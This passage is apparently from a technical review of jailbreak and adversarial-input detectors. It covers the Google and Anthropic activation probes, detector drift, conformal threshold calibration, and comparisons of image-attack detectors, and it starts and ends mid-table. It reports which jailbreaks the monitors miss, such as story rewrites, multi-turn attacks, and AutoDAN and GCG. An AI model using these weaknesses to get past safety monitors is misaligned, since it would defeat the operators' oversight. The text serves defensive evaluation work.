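| Missed, attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed, attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
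| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe had never seen a long prompt in training. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

When all the tests were combined, with false alarms on ordinary traffic given the most weight, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash Lite, the smallest model. The researchers' claim, repeated in Section 2, that their probes had a lower error rate than the language models therefore doesn't hold for the two larger models. The probe still performs well for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

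The training data took a lot of work to assemble. Security experts collected and labelled short attacks and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a famous breach happened. The researchers added synthetic conversations and ordinary user traffic with personal information removed.

### Anthropic's probe

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Google reached similar designs independently. Both put a probe in front of a larger classifier. Google's probe reads one middle layer, while Anthropic's, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads every layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each embedding, reading every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times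 as many.

Anthropic's probe monitors the reply as the model writes it, so it has to give a score at every token. This makes training harder because each label covers a whole conversation. If a harmful conversation begins with a harmless greeting, ordinary training would push the probe to treat the greeting as suspicious.

To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so one stray value has little effect, and give more weight in training to the positions with the highest scores. With average scores of −3, −1 and +4 at three positions, the weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. A harmful label then affects the third position almost exclusively, so the greeting can keep its low score. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

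The training data consists of synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, generated from written rules about what to allow. A larger classifier labelled them. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve it.

With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so the final system averages their scores whenever the probe passes a conversation on to the classifier.

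The whole system described in Section 2 adds about 1% to compute and flagged 0.05% of live queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% published for its first system. In the newer paper's comparison, the older system refuses 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop only about 32%. A cascade without a probe did slightly better, at 0.036%, but used eight times as much compute. The saving in compute is therefore much clearer than the reduction in false alarms.

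The evidence on security is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older system. At the older rate, they would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally skilful, which they aren't, but it shows that a single discovery is weak evidence of a lower rate. In the system's favour, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

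Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's embeddings than its output. It helps the defender that outsiders cannot see the embeddings or the probe. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and their probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Which detectors need hostile examples?

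None of these detectors has to search a collection of stored prompts for each request, but most of them learned from hostile examples.

| Detector | Hostile examples used in development | Kept in service |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Plain harmful requests, for the threshold | Threshold |
| FJD | Jailbreaks, to choose the temperature | Instruction and temperature |
| FJD-LI | Jailbreaks | Learned instruction |
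| SPD | Successful jailbreaks | SVM, including summaries of some training prompts |
| Gist token | Harmful questions and answers, no jailbreaks | Token and small classifier |
| Google's probe | Expert-labelled attacks and synthetic conversations | Weights |
| Anthropic's probe | Synthetic harmful conversations | Weights |

The perplexity filter comes closest to a detector that needs only benign prompts, since an operator could use them to set its threshold. It is also the easiest to evade, because an attacker only has to write readable text. The detectors that work best against readable attacks all use hostile examples, which their operators must keep up to date.

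### How long does the training last?

Piet and colleagues measured this with JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. Their detector is a separate 3-billion-parameter model, so it does not reuse the protected model's pass, but any detector trained on known attacks has the same problem.

The detector was trained on the first month of prompts and then tested in three versions. One stayed fixed, one was retrained every week with correct human labels for all the prompts so far, and one was retrained every week using its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the fixed version caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the period and 94.5% in the last month. Both retrained versions caught 99.7% overall, so the detector's own labels worked as well as human ones.

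This result depends on a good start, as the next table shows. It gives true positive rates.

| Set-up | FPR | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
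| One month of initial labels, only a final layer trained | 1% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The last row matters most for probes because Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on top, which is close to how a probe works. The classifier did as well as the full detector when updated with human labels, but when updated with its own labels it did worse than with no update. An operator who wants to keep a probe current may therefore have to pay for human labels.

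The dataset may also make self-labelling look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates, each combined with different harmful requests, so the same wording recurs many times after the detector first recognises a template. Real attackers may vary their wording more, and a detector that mistakes a new jailbreak for a benign prompt will then train on the wrong label.

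Retraining also requires some of the storage that these detectors otherwise avoid. The detector needs no stored samples to check a prompt, but Piet and colleagues kept all earlier prompts to retrain it each week. When they used only the half for which the detector's output was least certain, the true positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate.

Weekly retraining on its own labels did not prepare the detector for new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful replies. Neither kind appears in the dataset. A second method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. When a reply looks harmful, active monitoring separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many different kinds of harmful reply result. This takes at least ten more model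 runs for each suspicious prompt, so it suits a background search for new attacks better than a check on every request.

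## How is the alarm threshold set without adversarial examples?

An operator with no attacks to test on usually chooses an acceptable false positive rate (FPR) and finds the matching threshold from benign scores alone, because finding the threshold that best separates attacks from benign inputs would require examples of both. Yun and colleagues do this for RLT, their layer-based detector, and *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does it for language models that screen email.

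### The rule

Let α be the target FPR and n the number of held-out benign inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in fitting the detector. The operator then takes three steps:

1. Score the n inputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Use the kth score as the threshold, and flag every new input that scores above it.

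For n = 500 and α = 5%, 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, which rounds up to k = 476. The threshold is the 476th-lowest score, and 24 of the 500 benign inputs score above it.

The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past scores to bound future error rates. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a textbook on the subject.

The only assumption behind the limit on the FPR is that the old and new benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For example, 501 photographs are exchangeable if someone shuffles them and calls the last one "new", but not if the first 500 come from an old camera and the last from its replacement.

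The proof works by counting ranks. When one new benign score is added to the 500 old ones, any of the 501 scores is equally likely to be the new one, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. It exceeds the threshold only if it has one of the 25 ranks from 477 to 501, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. In general, n + 1 − k of the n + 1 ranks lead to an alarm. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the share of ranks that lead to an alarm is at most α. Ties can only lower the FPR, because the rule doesn't flag an input whose score equals the threshold.

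Very low targets need more data. With 500 benign inputs and α = 0.1%, k is 501, but there is no 501st score, so the only safe choice is to flag nothing. For k to be at most n, α(n + 1) must be at least 1. A target of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 benign inputs, and with exactly 999, the threshold is their highest score.

The operator must also finish the detector before scoring these inputs. RLT's add-on networks, for example, probably reconstruct their training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would be too low.

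Once the threshold is set, the operator can delete the inputs and their scores and keep only the threshold. RLT is a partial exception, because it needs two lists of benign scores to compute its score (Section 4).

### No promise about attacks

The proof doesn't show that the detector catches attacks. A detector that gave every input a random score would meet the same guarantee, and at a 5% target false-alarm rate it would catch about 5% of attacks.

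Bista and colleagues' results show how much detection can vary under the same rule. They set a 1% target for three models that score emails as legitimate or as phishing and spam:

| Model | Different scores it gave | FPR | Unwanted emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed by a prompt | 11 | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, instructed by a prompt | 10 | 0.1% | 56.4% |

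GPT-4o did badly partly because it used few distinct scores. Lowering its threshold by one step would have caught 88.7% of unwanted emails, but with an FPR of 1.5%, so the rule required the stricter step. Averaging three GPT-4o runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%, but took three times the compute.

### How many benign inputs are enough?

The proof bounds the average FPR over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the FPR for a particular set can exceed the target. If there are no ties, the true FPR for a randomly drawn set follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. For 500 inputs and a 5% target, its mean is 5.0% and its standard deviation is about 1.0 percentage point, so around a third of operators would have a true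 FPR below 4% or above 6%.

Yun and colleagues measured how the size of the calibration set affects RLT's false positive rate on CIFAR-10, with a target rate of 5%. For each size below 5,000, they drew 100 calibration sets and measured the rate on 5,000 other images.

| Benign images used for calibration | Mean FPR | Standard deviation | 95% of sets at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
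| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 points | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |
| 5,000 | 5.58% | (one set) | |

The means are all slightly above 5%, but this doesn't contradict the proof. All the calibration sets came from one pool of 5,000 images, and the test images were the same each time. With the full pool, there were 279 false alarms instead of the expected 250, a difference that chance can easily produce. The shared pool also makes the spread at 2,500 images too small, because two random halves of the pool have about half their images in common. For independent sets, the Beta distribution gives a spread of 0.44 points.

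Reliably meeting a strict false-positive target takes many more benign inputs than the minimum. With a 0.1% target, about 14% of calibration sets of 999 inputs would give a true false-positive rate above 0.2%, compared with about 0.5% of sets of 9,999.

### When benign inputs change

More data cannot help if the new benign inputs differ from the old ones. Yun and colleagues set a threshold on ordinary images and applied it to benign images altered in five ways. They then set a new threshold for each kind of change, using images altered in the same way.

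| Benign change | FPR with the old threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

If a service began accepting low-resolution pictures, its detector could therefore reject almost four out of five of them. False alarms may rise by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. In a separate test with noise of up to 32/255, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced 17.51%, three and a half times the target, while one set for 1% produced 12.38%, about twelve times the target. Noise of up to 8/255 made little difference to either rate.

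Bista and colleagues show that, in general, the FPR is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign inputs. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. For pixelation, ε must have been at least about 0.74 to allow the observed rise in FPR. An operator can't know ε in advance, so the limit is of little use without samples of the new inputs.

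Recalibration restores the FPR by raising the threshold, so attacks that score between the old and new thresholds get through. Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks RLT catches after recalibration. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured this loss for jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions, then switched to prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of the real prompts, depending on the language model. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5% or less, but average detection fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

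A small change in the threshold can also determine whether most attacks of one type get through. MTK, a detector that compares prompts with stored ones, caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

### What the operator must keep collecting

An operator who stores no samples therefore still needs fresh benign inputs whenever the system or its users change (Section 2). *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) recommends recalibrating when the data drift rather than at fixed intervals.

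The calibration inputs have to cover all the ordinary variation in the images the detector will be used on. Yun and colleagues tested this with a related score that can't serve as a detector because it needs the original image. When they calibrated it on noisy images alone, it flagged 65.60% of harmlessly cropped images. Calibrating on a mixture of noisy, cropped and flipped images kept the false positive rate between 4.26% and 5.61% for all three types. However, the score detected only 88.41% of attacks after this calibration, compared with 96.12% after calibration on cropped images alone.

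The easiest benign inputs to collect are those the detector has already let through, but calibrating on them sets the threshold too low because the highest-scoring inputs are missing. If a detector flags 5% of benign inputs and the operator recalibrates on the other 95%, the new threshold flags 5% of those as well, so the true FPR rises to 9.75%. Repeating this raises it to 14.3%. A random sample of all traffic, including flagged inputs, avoids the problem, but a person then has to remove any attacks from it.

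### Updating the threshold without labels

Checking samples by hand takes time, so several researchers have tried to recalibrate on unlabelled live traffic. The simplest method sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent inputs. This works if those inputs are all benign. But if 50 of 1,000 recent inputs are attacks, the threshold flags only about ten inputs, so it can catch at most about 20% of the attacks.

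In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this with a synthetic-speech detector they had fitted only on genuine speech. The simple method caught 70.7% of fakes when the recent recordings contained none, but 17.2% when 5% were fake and 9.2% when 10% were. A second method sets the threshold a fixed number of typical deviations above the median score. A few extreme scores hardly change the median or the typical deviation, and this method still caught 62.3% of fakes when 5% of the recent recordings were fake and 57.1% when 10% were.

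Neither method helped when the recordings themselves changed. On a newer dataset with different sources, compression formats and speech generators, the detector caught 74.8% of fakes at the old threshold but wrongly flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings. Resetting the threshold reduced false alarms to about 1% of genuine recordings, but the detector then caught only about 1.5% of fakes. A threshold chosen with labels did no better, because too many genuine recordings scored as high as the fakes. In such a case, the operator has to refit the detector.

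In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) proposes a method called CDC. It makes a cautious estimate, π, of the share of outliers in recent traffic, then flags at most a share α(1 − π) of that traffic. This guarantees an FPR of at most α, even if every flagged input is benign, provided that π is not below the true share of outliers. CDC was tested on inputs unlike the training data, not on deliberate attacks, so its results carry over to adversarial inputs only by analogy.

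In 1,695 tests where drift had raised the false positive rate well above a 10% target, CDC lowered the rate to 4.2% on average and never let it exceed the target. CDC typically caught about two thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labels.

CDC would be much harder to use at the low FPRs that operators want, because it subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the share of inputs it may flag. The allowance is √(ln(2/η) ÷ 2n) + 1/n, where n is the number of recent inputs and η sets the level of confidence. With η = 0.05 and 4,000 recent inputs, the allowance is about 2.2 percentage points, so CDC would flag nothing at a 1% target. To flag anything, it would need more than 18,000 recent inputs at a 1% target and more than 1.8 million at a 0.1% target.

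Balachandran also proves that no method can avoid some loss without labels. Suppose the target is 10%, and 145 of the last 1,000 inputs score above the old threshold instead of the usual 100. There are two possible explanations:

- All 1,000 inputs are benign, and benign scores have drifted upwards.
- Fifty inputs are attacks that score like the most unusual benign inputs, and 95 of the other 950 are ordinary false alarms.

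The scores can be identical in both cases. To keep the FPR at 10% in the first case, a method must raise the threshold until it flags only 100 of the 145 inputs. In the second case, the same threshold catches only 100 of the 145 attacks, or 69%.

A few labels can settle the question. In the second case, about a third of the 145 inputs are attacks, so a person who checked ten at random would have only about a 1.5% chance of finding none. *ASAT* (2025) describes a detector that uses human labels to update both its scores and its threshold. The paper assumes the labels are correct and leaves changing conditions to future work.

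Adding unlabelled inputs to a stored set is riskier than using them to move a threshold. Balachandran tested detectors that added suspicious inputs to a stored set of outliers. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, benign inputs ended up making up more than 90% of the set, and average AUC fell by 16.3 percentage points. An operator who stores no samples avoids this failure.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

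The next table applies Yun and colleagues' FGSM detection rates from Section 1 to one million inputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks.

| FPR | TPR | False alarms | Attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 9,990 | 577 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 49,950 | 868 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 99,900 | 954 | 0.9% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 291 more attacks and adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 137 for each extra attack caught. Going from 5% to 10% adds about 579 false alarms for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking a user to upload a photograph again is a minor nuisance, but reviewing 50,000 images a day would take a large team of analysts.

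### Choosing the target

Yun and colleagues combine benign and attacked inputs in one figure, overall system accuracy:

A = (1 − p) × C + p × R

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, C is the share of benign inputs that the classifier gets right and the detector lets through, and R is system robust accuracy. The table uses the same FGSM test. The first row is calculated from the accuracy of the classifier alone.

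| FPR | C | R | A at p = 0.1% | A at p = 1% | A at p = 10% | A at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.49% | 25.75% | **92.42%** | **91.82%** | 85.82% | 59.12% |
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 91.75% | 91.57% | **89.74%** | 81.60% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 88.53% | 88.56% | 88.83% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 84.61% | 84.73% | 85.87% | **90.93%** |

On this measure, having no detector is best when attacks make up less than about 1.6% of inputs. A 1% FPR is best from there up to about 14%, a 5% FPR from about 14% to 41%, and a 10% FPR for some range above that.

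But the formula treats a successful attack as no worse than a rejected benign input, which is rarely true. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the detector with a 1% FPR is worth having if a successful attack does at least 16 times as much harm as a rejected benign input. Moving to a 5% FPR is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 160 times as much harm.

An operator often doesn't know the attack rate, but Yun and colleagues prove that A is always at least C × R. This product is 65.55% at a 1% FPR, 81.04% at 5% and 82.28% at 10%, so they choose 10%. However, A is a weighted average of C and R, so it is also at least the smaller of the two, which is a tighter bound than the product. The smaller value is 71.43% at a 1% FPR, 88.53% at 5% and 84.60% at 10%, so an operator who wants the best worst case should choose 5%.

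If the operator knows that the attack rate is at most p′, Yun and colleagues add (1 − p′)(C − R) to the product whenever C is larger than R. With p′ = 1%, this raises the limit for a 1% FPR to 85.69%, the highest of the three. A simpler calculation again gives a higher limit. When C is larger than R, accuracy is lowest when the attack rate equals p′, and the table gives 91.57% for that case. Judged by this worst case, a 1% FPR remains the best choice until p′ reaches about 16%, and a 5% FPR is best above that.

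All these comparisons need a value for R, which depends on the attack and takes adversarial examples to measure. Moving from a 5% to a 10% FPR raised R by almost 6 percentage points under FGSM but by only about 1 point, from 88.86% to 89.90%, under AutoAttack. The threshold rule needs only benign inputs, but it doesn't specify which α to use.

An operator with no attacks to test on can start with the number of false alarms that staff can review. If staff can review 1,000 a day from a million inputs, the target false alarm rate is 0.1%, and setting the threshold reliably requires about 10,000 benign inputs.

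## How much accuracy is lost or kept compared with detectors that keep reference sets?

In published tests, the best detectors that store no samples have mostly matched or beaten those that keep a reference set. They tend to fall a few points behind when the other detector was trained on the attack being tested. Yun and colleagues made the fullest comparison, testing their layer-based detector, RLT, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier and on ImageNet with a DenseNet-121.

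The table gives AUC as a percentage. LID and LNG learn from labelled attacks, so each has one score for attacks absent from its training data (unseen) and one for attacks in it (seen). DkNN, BEYOND and RLT have a single score because they are fitted without attacks.

| Test | DkNN | LID, unseen | LID, seen | LNG, unseen | LNG, seen | BEYOND | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 61.55 | 71.08 | 73.61 | 98.51 | 99.88 | 98.89 | 99.85 |
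| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.22 | 61.33 | 67.98 | 63.14 | 91.39 | 99.28 | 99.37 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 52.12 | 55.57 | 56.33 | 58.47 | 84.03 | 99.16 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 59.46 | 66.18 | 85.94 | 94.71 | 98.82 | 99.27 | 95.95 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 89.16 | 90.32 | 99.24 | 96.85 | 99.53 | 97.59 | 97.60 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 78.00 | 52.56 | 98.09 | 89.61 | 98.42 | 96.26 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet, CW | 68.91 | – | 58.83 | – | 86.05 | 95.46 | 91.19 |

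On CIFAR-10 under PGD, LNG drops from 91.39% to 63.14% when its training data lack that attack, while RLT scores 99.37% in both cases. Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 attacks, LNG scores 93.5% on attacks in its training data and 78.7% on unseen ones, compared with 98.8% for RLT. The two are much closer on ImageNet, where LNG averages 99.0% on FGSM and PGD when trained on them and RLT averages 98.8%.

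But a detector that stores no samples can still perform poorly. Yun and colleagues also tested a 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues, which doesn't look up neighbours either. Its AUC on AutoAttack was 53.55%, only slightly better than DkNN's.

### Where RLT falls behind

RLT does worse than another detector in several tests, and the gaps are larger than they look. At an AUC of 98.82%, a benign input scores higher than an attacked one in 1.18% of pairs. At 95.95%, this happens in 4.05% of pairs, more than three times as often.

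| Test | Better detector | RLT | Wrongly ordered pairs, better detector and RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Square | LNG, seen: 98.82% | 95.95% | 1.2%, 4.1% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | LNG, seen: 99.53% | 97.60% | 0.5%, 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, vision transformer | LID: 91.05% | 88.18% | 9.0%, 11.8% |
| ImageNet, CW | BEYOND: 95.46% | 91.19% | 4.5%, 8.8% |

LNG leads on Square only when it has examples of that attack. Without them it scores 94.71%, slightly below RLT. BEYOND relies on a second network and keeps no reference set, so its lead on CW doesn't come from one.

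The gaps in the main table may not carry over to transformers, because LID did far better against PGD with the transformer than with ResNet-110. On CIFAR-10, its AUC under PGD was 82.89% with the transformer, compared with 61.33% or 67.98% with ResNet-110. RLT's lead over LID on that attack therefore shrank from more than 31 points to about 8, and on CIFAR-100 it was only about 3. The different attack budgets (0.03 for the transformer and 0.02 for ResNet-110) may account for part of the change. RLT kept a large lead on CW, at 99.99% against 67.90% and 74.37%.

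### Why labelled attacks help, and how they mislead

The gains on attacks seen in training seem to come more from the labels than from the stored samples. DkNN stores samples but is not trained on attacks, and it performs close to chance on much of CIFAR-10. LID stores only benign samples, but training it on attacks that included PGD raised its ImageNet AUC on PGD from 52.56% to 98.09%.

An invented example shows how the same labels can help with one attack and hurt with another. Suppose a detector takes two measurements, A and B, of each input. For benign inputs, A and B vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. CW attacks raise A and don't change B, so a detector trained on CW learns to flag high values of A and ignore B. A benign-only detector has no attack examples to show which measurement matters, so it adds the squares of both. Each threshold in the table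 gives a 5% false positive rate.

| Input | A | B | Trained on CW: flags A above 1.64 | Benign-only: flags A² + B² above 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW attack | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2, flagged | 4.84, missed |
| New attack | −0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5, missed | 9.25, flagged |

The trained detector uses all its allowed false alarms on the measurement that matters for CW, so it catches a fairly weak CW attack that the other detector misses. But it cannot detect the new attack, which it scores as slightly safer than a typical benign input.

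LNG can also fail if a new attack moves an image to where the nearest stored samples are ordinary members of the false class. Their "benign" labels then make LNG more likely to classify the image as benign. Adding labelled examples of the new attack should help with both problems, but someone has to notice the attack first.

How much accuracy a detector loses on a new attack depends on how similar that attack is to the ones it was trained on. In almost the same comparison, He et al. (2022) trained LID and LNG only on CW before testing them on unseen attacks. LNG detected FGSM and Square well, but not PGD or AutoAttack. DkNN also keeps a reference set, but its scores are identical for seen and unseen attacks, so not all detectors with reference sets do worse on unseen attacks.

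Training LNG only on CW also makes the test harsher than what most operators would face. Anyone collecting attacks for a detector can generate PGD examples with standard software and would surely include some. A more realistic test would train LNG on every attack but one and measure AUC on the one left out. The comparison has no such test, so LNG's 28-point loss on PGD probably overstates how much a detector with a reasonably varied reference set would lose on a new attack.

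### Fewer parameters, more arithmetic

Yun and colleagues give these costs for a detector that protects ResNet-110:

| Detector | Parameters | Multiple of ResNet-110 | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 2.59 million | 1.5 | 0.491 billion |
| LNG | 8.33 million | 4.8 | 0.286 billion |
| BEYOND | 20.62 million | 11.9 | 0.715 billion |

RLT has less than a third of LNG's parameters but needs 72% more operations. Which matters more depends on whether the operator is short of memory or processing time.

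The table's figures for LNG and BEYOND appear to come from an earlier paper by He and colleagues, which listed 7.95 million parameters for LNG and 19.67 million for BEYOND. Both parameter counts in the table are about 1.048 times as large, the ratio of 2²⁰ to a million, so the two papers probably report the same counts in different units. If so, the table also repeats the earlier figure of 0.715 billion operations for BEYOND, which seems to cover only one of its 51 passes.

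RLT's operation count may be too low as well. A standard ResNet-110 needs about 0.25 billion multiplications for one CIFAR-10 image, so 0.491 billion is roughly enough for two passes, which would match RLT with one altered copy of the input. With four copies, the extra passes alone would take about a billion. One copy worked almost as well as four, so an operator can use one and run fewer operations, but the accuracy and operation-count tables may describe different versions of the detector.

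Operation counts are also a poor guide to speed. In tests by He and colleagues, LNG took 9.22 seconds and BEYOND took 1.12 seconds, although LNG had the lower count. They attribute LNG's slower speed to calculating distances to the reference set. That step needs little arithmetic (Section 3), so slow memory access or an inefficient program is a more likely cause. Yun and colleagues' comparison of computation leaves out running times, so it doesn't show whether RLT is faster than LNG in practice.

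### How fair is the comparison?

RLT mostly outperforms BEYOND in a comparison run by RLT's own developers, and BEYOND mostly outperformed its rivals in an earlier comparison run by its developers. This is normal in the field, but people tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

Yun and colleagues may not have rerun LNG. Its nine CIFAR-10 scores are identical to two decimal places in both papers, and they lack the standard deviations given for the other detectors. Copying published scores avoids the risk of running another team's software incorrectly, but it also means that LNG and RLT may have been tested on different attacked images, even with the same nominal budgets.

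The DkNN scores are more doubtful. An AUC of 51.22% on PGD is close to chance, yet Mizrahi and colleagues got an F1 score of 77.8 from DkNN on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. If half the images were attacked, that score requires a true positive rate at least 43 percentage points above the false positive rate, which a detector with an AUC near 50% would not normally reach. Mizrahi and colleagues used a different classifier, ResNet-50, and a larger perturbation budget of 8/255. They also picked the best threshold afterwards, but that alone can't produce a gap this large. DkNN is probably a better detector than the main table suggests, at least in some settings.

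RLT's developers chose its starting layers by testing on attacks, so it had some help from them too, but this matters little for the comparison with LNG. Using the same starting layer for both of RLT's scores lowered its result by at most 3.55 points on PGD, which would leave RLT at about 95.8%, still above LNG's 91.39% on seen attacks.

RLT's near-perfect AUC of 99.99% on AutoAttack conflicts with another result in the same paper. In a test with the same dataset, classifier and perturbation budget (8/255), RLT caught only 88.86% of AutoAttack images at a 5% false positive rate and 93.87% at 50%. The remaining 6.13% of attacked images scored lower than half of the benign ones. Together with the rates at 10% and 25%, this means the AUC can be at most about 96.2%. The two results may come from different training runs. An AUC of 96.2% would still beat LNG's 84.03%, but it would put RLT behind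 BEYOND.

The gap between RLT and BEYOND is also smaller when they are compared by detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The next table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | RLT, protecting ResNet-110 | BEYOND, protecting ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.84% | 86.16% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 82.80% |
| CW | 90.46% | 91.48% |
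| AutoAttack | 88.86% | 93.42% |

BEYOND did slightly better on three attacks and much worse on PGD. The numbers come from separate papers and different classifiers, so the small differences mean little. The two papers' main comparisons give only AUC for LNG, LID and DkNN, so they don't show how many attacks those detectors would catch at a false positive rate an operator could accept.

### Other researchers get other rankings

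Mizrahi and colleagues provide a fairly independent test of storage against no storage, because they invented neither DkNN, which stores benign embeddings, nor feature squeezing, which stores nothing. These are average F1 scores over three datasets and three classifiers, at 8/255:

| Attack | DkNN | Feature squeezing | Feature squeezing, with scores below 66.7 raised to 66.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
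| PGD | 86.4 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| CW | 80.7 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| AutoAttack | 78.7 | 69.0 | 78.3 |

DkNN and feature squeezing each have the higher published average on two attacks. But DkNN's wins come from the VGG classifiers, where some of feature squeezing's scores were far below the 66.7 that a detector would score by flagging every image (Section 5). The last column corrects for this, and DkNN's lead on AutoAttack almost disappears. In this test, DkNN's reference set gave it little or no accuracy advantage over feature squeezing, one of the simplest alternatives.

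Kaul and colleagues at Fujitsu found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, their detector, which uses stored neighbours, had F1 scores of 93 to 98 across six attacks and two classifiers, while BEYOND had scores of 57 to 82. BEYOND scored 70 against PGD attacks on a ResNet-18, but the detection rate its developers reported for the same dataset and type of classifier implies an F1 score of about 88.

Some of the competing detectors in the Fujitsu comparison appear to have been badly set up. BEYOND scored 57 on the Square attack, again below the score for flagging every image. The Mahalanobis detector scored between 65 and 67 on all six attacks against the vision transformer, which is about the score for flagging everything. MagNet mostly scored 3 or less, so it must have flagged almost no attacks. Feature squeezing was only 60.9% accurate on FGSM, although Mizrahi and colleagues found it better than every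 rival on that attack.

Kaul and colleagues didn't test RLT, LNG or DkNN, and Yun and colleagues didn't test the Fujitsu detector, so no experiment has compared the strongest recent detector that keeps a reference set with the strongest small one that doesn't. We can't tell which is better from their published scores, because they use different classifiers, attacks and measures. The disagreements show that a detector's score can change between laboratories by more than the few points that separate RLT from LNG on seen attacks.

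### When the attacker knows the detector

All the scores so far were measured against attackers who were unaware of the detector. Yun and colleagues also tested RLT against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. They reused He and colleagues' published results for BEYOND and four older detectors. The table shows system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Budget and FPR | RLT | BEYOND | DLA | SID | SPAM | Trapdoor |
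|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
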